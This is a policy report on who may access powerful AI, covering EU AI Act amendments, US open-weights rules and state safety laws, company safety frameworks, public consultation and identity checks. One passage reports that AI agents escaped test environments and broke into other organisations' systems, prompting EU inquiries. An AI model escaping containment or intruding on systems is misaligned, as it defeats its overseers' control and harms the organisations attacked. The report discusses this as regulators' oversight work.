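Lawmakers also kept the rights assessment. Deployers may now include in it parts of the data protection assessment that many of them must already write, as ECNL had recommended. Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights lost the power they had under the old Article 77 to demand documents about a high-risk system from the company. They must now apply to the market regulator, which has to obtain the documents for them without undue delay. Lawmakers described this as a clarification and left intact any powers these bodies have under other laws.

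One change in the Omnibus set privacy against protection from discrimination, two interests that rights groups usually defend together. Developers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The change extends this permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI. Lawmakers argue that a biased tool for granting permits can shut people out of public services even if it is not high-risk, and that nobody can measure ethnic bias without data on ethnicity. EDRi and its partners consider the safeguards too weak and expect the use of sensitive data to become routine in AI development.

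After a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, Parliament and the Council also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. It prohibits AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that produce child abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers both tools built for the purpose and general image generators that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. EDRi accepted that the harm was real but called the drafting rushed.

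This ban could affect who can obtain open image models, because a developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. Lawmakers tried to allow for this by limiting the ban to systems that produce the images without "significant technical modification", and by requiring developers to take only the corrective steps that are reasonable for the way they released the system. The risk to publishers of open image models will probably depend on whether a few hours of retraining by a user counts as significant modification.

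### The power to restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with independent experts. Under *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, it "may request providers to" reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company that does not comply with such a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

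A restriction of this kind could take a model away from every user in the EU at once, much as the US order of June 2026 did worldwide. The European procedure is more open and can include a formal dialogue with the developer beforehand. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital under which developers also have procedural rights. Users have no such rights, so a company that has built its business on the model, or a blind person who relies on it to read, has no right to a hearing before it is withdrawn. Gardhouse and colleagues also found the Act lacking in how fairly it shares out the benefits of AI agents.

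The first serious test of the rules concerns models that were not yet on sale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office sent both companies questions, and KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the office had received their replies by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, though a Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

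Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing, since it exempts research before a product goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during tests but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this reading, the Commission could act against a model that has never been available to the public. Otherwise, a company could keep its most dangerous systems for its own staff and remain largely outside the Act.

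Civil society has no formal part in such a case. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build on a model can file a complaint about its developer. Rights groups and ordinary users have to complain about an AI system rather than the model itself, which anyone may do. The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, including the leading chatbots. The AI Office can open an inquiry in response to a complaint about one of these systems, but it has no duty to do so or to tell the complainant what it decided.

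## Open model weights and state safety laws in the United States, 2023–2025

While EU lawmakers were negotiating lighter duties for open models, the US government was asking whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models. In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on this question and recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran the inquiry.

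The order concerned "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

### The NTIA inquiry

NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published on 26 February, requested comments on risks, benefits and possible rules. NTIA counted 332 replies, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* puts the number at 362.

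Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, organised the *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), addressed to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Nearly 50 organisations and academics signed it, according to Mozilla (2024). They agreed that open models can greatly benefit society and wanted any restriction to be based on evidence of the risk that openness adds. They also asked for a chance to comment if the government proposed export controls on models.

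Some commenters thought the Constitution limited what the government could do. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits restrictions on publishing open models, much as Daniel Bernstein had argued about encryption code. The argument is harder to make for model weights than for source code, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn the author's ideas.

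Other rights groups wanted much tighter control over releases. In 2023 Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the privacy group EPIC had proposed that companies show a large model to be harmless before releasing it, as drug makers do with medicines, The Verge reported. The joint letter instead expected the government to produce evidence before it restricted anyone.

### What open weights add to existing dangers

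Much of the debate concerned marginal risk. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2024 comment by academics, defined this as how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or older technologies such as search engines.

NTIA used a similar test in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater than that from closed models, greater than that from other technologies and smaller models, and additional to the risk from weights already public. For example, convincing fraudulent emails written by a new open model are not a marginal risk if a closed chatbot will write the same emails for anyone who asks, if ordinary software can write them equally well, or if criminals have already downloaded an older model that can write them.

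The main objection to releasing weights openly is that nobody can recall them. Mistral, for instance, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could stop distribution. A government that wrongly delays a release can allow it later, but it cannot reverse a release that proves dangerous.

The marginal-risk test can also miss risk that accumulates across releases. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single model failing the test. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. It also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after the model was public.

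Restricting open model weights has immediate drawbacks. Academics and non-profits can study the internal workings of open models without a company's permission, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to the developer. In July 2024 NTIA found that no available model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did, though it was less sure about cyberattacks.

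NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks, or simply promoting openness, and chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect evidence, set thresholds and keep the ability to restrict access later. Officials could get early warning of risks by testing the best closed models, since open models tended to match them within months or years. This was a reasonable response to the 2024 evidence, but it depended on officials testing those models and acting before an open equivalent appeared.

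### Two drafts of the misuse guidance

The same month, the AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, published draft voluntary guidance on preventing misuse of these models. TechFreedom's *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models* criticized the draft for ignoring the benefits of openness. In a comment published by the Mercatus Center (2024), a research fellow called the draft's treatment of open-source AI "something of an inconvenient afterthought". Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* likewise said the draft focused on large companies with closed models.

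NIST published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk to measure | Compare the help a model gives with other tools available to an attacker | Same comparison, and the guidance as a whole now applies to the risk a model adds |
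| Giving more people access, including to weights | "Only when misuse risks are adequately managed" | Decide on the basis of the safeguards available and how well they work |
| Risk still too high | Decide whether to change, delay or cancel the release | Decide whether to change or delay the release |
| Protecting weights | "Manage the risks of model theft" | Prevent unauthorised access "if necessary" |
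| Misuse of published weights | Consider other ways to detect patterns of misuse | Keep a channel for reports and work with hosting platforms against harmful versions |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. The first draft already asked for protection against theft only where necessary to manage misuse, and both drafts warned that developers can do little to stop weights from spreading once published. The new wording on release matters more, because the original could have discouraged a cautious university from publishing a model whose later uses it could not control. But both versions were voluntary, and the first did not forbid open release.

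In its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST credited feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society, and said it had clarified the marginal-risk approach and made the guidance more proportionate for open developers. It is harder to establish whose comments influenced these changes. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta that includes universities and non-profits, had asked for a marginal-risk standard, less emphasis on theft, and reporting channels for open models. It later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, but Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software trade association, had also asked for a marginal-risk framework.

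Groups with different aims also claimed success. CDT (2025) saw several of its themes in the revision, including advice for other businesses in the supply chain as well as developers. The AI Alliance and the trade association had also requested this advice. The Center for AI Policy, which favoured stronger safety rules, recognised its feedback in the new text in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

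The clearest influence is on a more technical passage, which in the first draft asked developers to describe each test in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) called this too vague and suggested listing data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters and evaluator models. NIST added the same five items in the same order. This is strong evidence that academics' comments changed the text, but the change concerned what developers document and gave nobody new access to a model.

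NIST's first draft advised companies not to close the accounts of outside researchers who test models in good faith. In the same comment, Stanford HAI asked that companies also justify their decisions against researchers and let them appeal, which could have affected access. The second draft kept NIST's advice almost unchanged and added neither recommendation. Five days after it came out, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the guidance.

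### Export controls on closed weights

Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration also issued the first US export control on AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, combined it with worldwide controls on advanced chips. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about the scale of the largest models then in development. Developers generally needed a licence to export these weights, with an exception for some companies from allied countries. The control applied to copies of the weights, so it did not stop foreigners from using the models over the internet.

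The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could freely obtain, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. A company might therefore have needed a licence to give one foreign laboratory a copy of its model, but not to publish that model online. US export rules had made a similar exception for published information for decades. The bureau judged that the benefits of open models currently outweighed their risks, which was close to NTIA's conclusion.

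The 2024 joint letter had asked for public comment on any such proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments only after issuing the rule. The four-month comment period ended on 15 May 2025, the same day most of the rule's duties began, so officials had no time to answer the comments before companies had to comply. The bureau had logged 67 comments by mid-May.

On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The administration told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Much of the opposition had come from chip and cloud companies, which disliked the limits on hardware sales. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that before the rule came out, many in the industry had warned that it would harm American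 business. The withdrawal removed the control on closed weights before it had affected anyone, and the control had never applied to open weights.

### California's SB 1047

California came closer to making release depend on safety with Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In California, an outside group that helps develop a bill and campaigns for it can be its official sponsor. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality.

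The final bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer could not make such a model publicly available if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers also had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down.

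SB 1047 would also have affected who could train a powerful model. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, ask about the customer's business purpose, and be able to cut off the customer's access. In January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a related rule on identifying foreign cloud customers.

Publishers of open models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers or be responsible for everything others built from their models. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Under a later amendment, anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model would become responsible for the new version. These changes made it easier to release a model openly and comply with the bill, but publishers would still have to consider what others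 might do with the weights.

In August, Wiener made further changes, many of which Anthropic had requested. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal liability for false statements to it. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic's published letters are better evidence of influence than is available for most public-interest requests in this period.

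Civil society was divided over California's SB 1047. The bill's sponsors wanted a legal duty to prevent catastrophes, while Mozilla, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the company Hugging Face warned about its effect on open development. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

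Newsom's objection to regulating models by size was reasonable, since training cost is a crude measure of danger. But the bill addressed harms such as engineered pandemics, where a model's abilities may matter more than whether a bank or a hospital uses it. The sponsors had got their requests into the bill the legislature passed, but the veto blocked both the release condition and the customer checks, so developers and cloud customers kept their existing access.

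### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and ways to report incidents. Wiener used many of its ideas in Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety legislation.

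SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish employees who disclose certain dangers. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it. The framework must explain how the company considers its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but the state does not approve the decision, and the law sets no level of risk above which release is forbidden.

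Publishing weights counts as a release under SB 53, so developers of open models must also write the report. The security provisions apply to "unreleased" weights, so they do not prevent a company from publishing its weights. The law does not require operators of computing clusters to check their customers. An earlier version required independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

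In June 2025, New York's legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. That version prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's AI safety law. The amended law dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

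| Law | Condition for releasing a model | Checks on computing customers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes |
| SB 53, as signed in 2025 | Publish a report; no state limit on risk | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish information; no state limit on risk | No |

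The safety groups therefore got rules on disclosure but lost the conditions on release. SB 53 gives outsiders more information about a company's decisions, so they can point out when it breaks its own promises. It doesn't let them stop a release, and it doesn't give researchers a right to use a model if the company turns them away.

SB 53 contains one plan to widen access. CalCompute, which Wiener had first included in SB 1047, would be a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and others who could not otherwise afford the computing power. Under the law, a consortium with members from universities, labour organisations and public-interest groups would design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Economic Security California Action had campaigned for the idea, while large cloud companies had little reason to want a public competitor. The provision takes effect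 only if the legislature funds it, and the law does not itself create the cluster.

### The threat to disclosure laws

Disclosure requirements may be easier to pass than conditions on release, but they face a constitutional challenge. On 29 December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, later renamed SpaceXAI, sued over another California law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, would destroy the value of its trade secrets, and is too vague.

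The trial court refused to suspend AB 2013, and SpaceXAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The company wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws would survive. California argues for a much more lenient test, saying that buyers need accurate information. A broad ruling for the company could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois transparency law, while a ruling based only on trade secrets would probably do them less damage.

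EPIC, which fought encryption licensing in the 1990s, joined almost 30 organisations and individuals in supporting California. The two positions are compatible, because stopping someone from publishing code is different from requiring a company to describe a product it sells. But the case makes it risky for public-interest groups to rely on a very broad right to publish models without state interference, since companies can invoke the same right against the duty to disclose.

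### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration asked for comments on a national AI Action Plan in February 2025. Its final count was more than 10,000, above the 8,700 Faveri and colleagues reported. Most comments came from individuals, many of whom objected to AI companies training models on copyrighted work. More than 400 actors, directors and musicians made the same objection in an open letter.

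Companies disagreed about security but mostly wanted freedom to develop their products. OpenAI asked for protection from state AI laws and for a right to train on copyrighted material. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged the government to support open models, in which both had a commercial interest. Anthropic asked for stronger chip export controls and more government testing of models for national security risks.

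Non-profits were divided much as they had been in the NTIA inquiry. CDT and Mozilla supported open models, and CDT also wanted civil rights protections. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, asked for mandatory off-switches on the most powerful systems. This would be hard to reconcile with open weights, for the same reason that publishers had objected to SB 1047.

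The federal AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, strongly supported open weights. It let developers decide whether to publish their weights, with no licensing scheme, and directed agencies to encourage open models, partly because start-ups and researchers can use them without depending on one company. It also called for better access to computing power for academics and small firms. Over 90 labour, civil rights and other groups responded with a "People's AI Action Plan", arguing that the government had put the technology industry's interests ahead of the public's.

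### Requests that companies also made

Public-interest groups made clear requests on open weights, and the government largely did what they wanted, but it is much harder to trace those decisions to the groups. Stability AI, which publishes open models, also told NTIA to promote open innovation, and larger companies made the same case throughout the period. The Trump administration had its own motive too, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful open model in January 2025, which made it easier to argue that restrictions would leave the world using Chinese systems.

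The NTIA inquiry is the best evidence that comments mattered. The agency said it had based its findings largely on the comments and its meetings with outsiders, and that commenters generally supported the marginal-risk approach. New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) welcomed the report on behalf of a programme that had signed the joint letter. But NTIA had no earlier draft proposing restrictions, so there is no change in the text to attribute to anyone. The groups may still have helped to prevent a restriction.

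Requests that companies did not share are more useful to examine. Stanford HAI got more detailed reporting of safety tests but no appeal process for banned researchers. The sponsors of California's bills won a requirement to publish safety frameworks, which large companies already did voluntarily, but lost the release condition that most of those companies opposed. CalCompute remained in the text without guaranteed funding. In each case, officials accepted a request that placed little burden on companies but omitted or did not fund the part that would have changed who could use or release a powerful model.

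## Company safety frameworks and public consultation, 2023–2026

California's SB 53 made large developers publish safety frameworks, which several of them had been writing voluntarily since 2023. The idea came from METR, and Anthropic adopted the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The British government was then preparing the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and asked leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one.

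In the Seoul commitments, companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", they involved governments, civil society and the public, so a company could meet this commitment by stating that it had involved none of them.

### Civil society at the summits

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, reports that his group, Connected by Data, coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They complained that the summit was a closed event about remote risks, while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They wanted the communities most exposed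 to these harms to have an "equal seat at the table".

The government had invited some non-profits, including Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, both of which supported the letter. The signatories' complaint that civil society involvement was "selective and limited" was fairer than the claim that the summit had excluded civil society. They asked for a role in making rules but did not name a rule to change, which made their request hard to test. They did not address who should be able to use frontier models.

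Later summits had broader agendas. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the organisers consulted more than 10,000 people online, as well as experts from civil society. At the New Delhi summit a year later, one of the seven working groups dealt with wider access to AI resources. But the summit declarations were still voluntary agreements among governments.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, gives non-profits a more technical role. Yoshua Bengio leads the writing, and governments nominate most of the expert panel that advises him. Groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute have commented on drafts. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so reviewers can correct its account of a risk but cannot use it to propose rules on who may use a system.

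### What companies asked the public

AI companies also consulted the public directly. The best-documented attempt used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. For each prompt, a second model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then rewards the first model for giving answers like the one picked.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write the principles. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot participants had been confused. The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements. Each had to vote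 on at least 30 statements, if that many were available, before adding any. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which the moderators kept 275.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, then multiplied the two shares to get its score. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. If 95% of one group but only 40% of the other agreed, it scored 0.38. This scoring method kept a large group from imposing principles that a smaller one rejected. After merging similar statements, the team had 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023).

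About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public's model was slightly less biased across all nine social categories tested, including disability. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. Both models' answers were closer to the views of liberals than of conservatives.

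At least one participant proposed that "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". The moderators, whose criteria excluded anything irrelevant, technically infeasible or concerned with the product's capabilities, removed the statement. The removal was reasonable given the method, because a constitution helps a model choose between two answers and cannot determine who gets an account. The proposal, which would have shut out millions of people, also shows that the public might choose to narrow access.

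Anthropic took a principle on disability rights from the experiment's public constitution and added it to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models in March 2024. This meets the first three steps of the four-step test, with unusually clear evidence of where the text came from. But the principle affected how the models answered and didn't change who could use them.

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would each test a democratic process with at least 500 people. Its suggested questions included when an assistant should give medical, financial or legal advice and how it should treat disputed views about public figures. OpenAI limited the grants to model behaviour because it could test changes in behaviour experimentally, and it did not promise to follow the results. In the same announcement, it wrote that decisions about deploying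 the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied for grants. It also reports that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that won over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The same team always found a small group who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, but majority voting overruled them.

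For a later study, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

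The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the participants never read the Model Spec. The model that applied it was also trained on earlier human preference data, so its judgments might have matched people's even where the document was vague. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, deferred or rejected. Nobody showed the final proposals to the participants.

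This study came closest to addressing access when it covered sexual content, which a company might allow for adults and refuse to children. But OpenAI acknowledged that participants had judged erotica without weighing children's safety. None of these exercises let people decide who may use a model. All were consultation in Arnstein's sense, because the company kept the final decision.

### Who is consulted before a release

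The frameworks of the three companies leave release decisions to insiders, though Anthropic gives outsiders the most definite role.

| Company | Who decides | Role of outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Usually asked for feedback on risk reports; formal review required in some cases |
| OpenAI | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | May be asked about a proposed release |
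| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Involved "where required or appropriate" |

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must obtain a formal outside review only if two conditions hold. First, the report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Second, the published version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors.

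The outside review normally comes too late to affect the decision. The chief executive and the scaling officer approve the report, then send it to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week after that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move their review ahead of the board's. The reviewers may criticise the company publicly if they protect confidential information, but they assess the risk analysis and have no say in which customers get a model.

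The company itself chooses which users are exempt from some of its safeguards. In 2024 it described plans to relax some safeguards for partners, depending on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. Its current policy still allows exemptions from some filters for "trusted users", and it gives nobody outside the company a part in selecting them.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, OpenAI "may" seek independent opinions on whether a proposed release is safe, but is not required to. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

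Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is similarly open-ended about outside advice. It also lets the company give a new model to a few trusted testers without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities, if an internal body considers the risk acceptable. The company can therefore choose early users before it runs its main safety tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the document, judged it an improvement overall but found the governance section thin and external accountability limited.

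Companies also do not have to consult anyone when they rewrite these frameworks. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

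After readers pointed out two unclear passages in the policy, Anthropic clarified in April how it would measure a doubling of AI progress and that it remained free to pause development at any time. The company credited the readers but said that neither edit significantly changed the policy's substance.

### Access for testing

In March 2024 more than 100 researchers, lawyers and journalists signed an open letter about the account bans and lawsuits that people risked by testing AI models without permission. They asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research, and to let independent reviewers assess applications for access so that companies would not choose who tested their models.

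The companies mostly offered researchers money and invitations. OpenAI gave approved researchers up to $1,000 in model credits. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to attack an unreleased safeguard, with rewards of up to $15,000. Both schemes helped those who took part, but the companies still chose the participants. The EU's Code of Practice later required signatories to promise not to sue researchers.

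Companies had a security reason to be cautious about third-party access, and a project at the think tank RUSI tried to define it more precisely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Participants came from AI companies, government and civil society, and included Kevin Klyman, who had helped organise the 2024 letter. Google supported the project, financially or otherwise, which matters because the proposals concern what access companies like Google should grant.

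The RUSI report distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, and white-box access includes the weights, training data and development records. The report also assesses six more detailed types of access against seven security risks, such as theft of the model, accidental exposure, and access that continues after the work has ended. It rates how serious each risk is and proposes safeguards, such as time limits, for the developer or evaluator to apply.

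This could make a blanket refusal on security grounds harder to defend, since a company would have to explain which risk it feared and why the matching safeguard was inadequate. It doesn't replace the independent reviewers that the 2024 signatories wanted, because even a company with an excellent system for admitting evaluators securely can turn away those it expects to be critical.

Access for testing also differs from access for use. An evaluator may need an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, but only for a few weeks of study. A hospital needs the finished product every day and does not need to see the weights. Deliberately trying to defeat a safeguard can be part of the evaluator's job but a breach of the rules for the hospital. Vetted cybersecurity programmes are closer to access for use, because their members apply the model to their own work.

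More testing can therefore lead a company to release a model widely, if the results are reassuring, or to restrict it, if they reveal a danger. The public benefits from the tests either way, but a small firm that wants to use the model may end up with less access than before.

### The case for deciding alone

Companies and government agencies have the same two main objections to public input: delay and secrecy. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, which left little time to consult on each. Delay also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally applies equally to waiting for public comments while rivals release models.

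A company may have evidence that it cannot safely publish, and it may also see risks that survey participants do not. When OpenAI reviewed the proposals from its 2025 study, it considered whether looser rules would allow large-scale political manipulation, which nobody could have judged from a single conversation.

Critics reply that the companies also have a commercial interest in the answer. The Bletchley letter objected that the corporations building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules for those systems. Hurel and colleagues wrote, more mildly, that commercial pressure and the pace of development can leave well-meaning developers with blind spots.

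Anthropic's formal reviewers already see a nearly complete report and publish their judgment without the sensitive details, which weakens the secrecy argument. A company could arrange the same kind of review before a release and have the reviewers assess its restrictions on users too.

A company could consult the public in advance on most questions about eligibility and appeals, since these come up with each new model. The need to move quickly is a good reason not to hold a separate consultation for every model.

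Anthropic partly accepts the critics' point. Its policy leaves the company's own decisions to two executives, but Anthropic says in the same policy that third parties would ideally decide whether a developer's safety case is adequate. It wants this for all relevant frontier developers, and until that happens it will not commit unconditionally to its own recommendations for the industry.

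## Identity checks and vetted-user programmes, 2024–2026

When a government or company limits a powerful AI system to certain people, someone has to check who is applying. By 2026, applicants might have to prove their identity, employer or age and explain what they wanted to do with the system. Companies also kept monitoring people after giving them access.

| Check | What the person gives up | Who tends to be left out |
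|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A copy of the document and often a face scan | People without accepted ID, or who cannot safely give their name |
| Organisation | Registration details, names of staff, sometimes audit reports | New firms, informal groups, independent researchers |
| Estimated age | An analysis of how the person uses the service | Adults whom the software mistakes for children |
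| Proven age | Usually the same as for an identity document | Minors, and adults without accepted ID |
| Declared purpose | A description of work that may be confidential | People without a defined project or a professional record |
| Monitoring after entry | Stored prompts and answers that staff may review | Lawyers, journalists and others who owe someone confidentiality |

Persona checks IDs for both Anthropic and OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, as Willison noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also collects a template of Claude users' face geometry, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A leaked template does more lasting harm than a leaked password because the person cannot change it. Anthropic lets Persona use the data only to verify people and prevent fraud, but authorities can still obtain it with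 a valid legal demand. A court could therefore identify a researcher who studies police spyware, even if the researcher stays anonymous to the public.

It is hard to check what someone intends to do with a model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The request looks the same whether the user wants to repair the program or break into it. An identity document makes it harder for a banned user to come back under another name, though it does not reveal intentions either.

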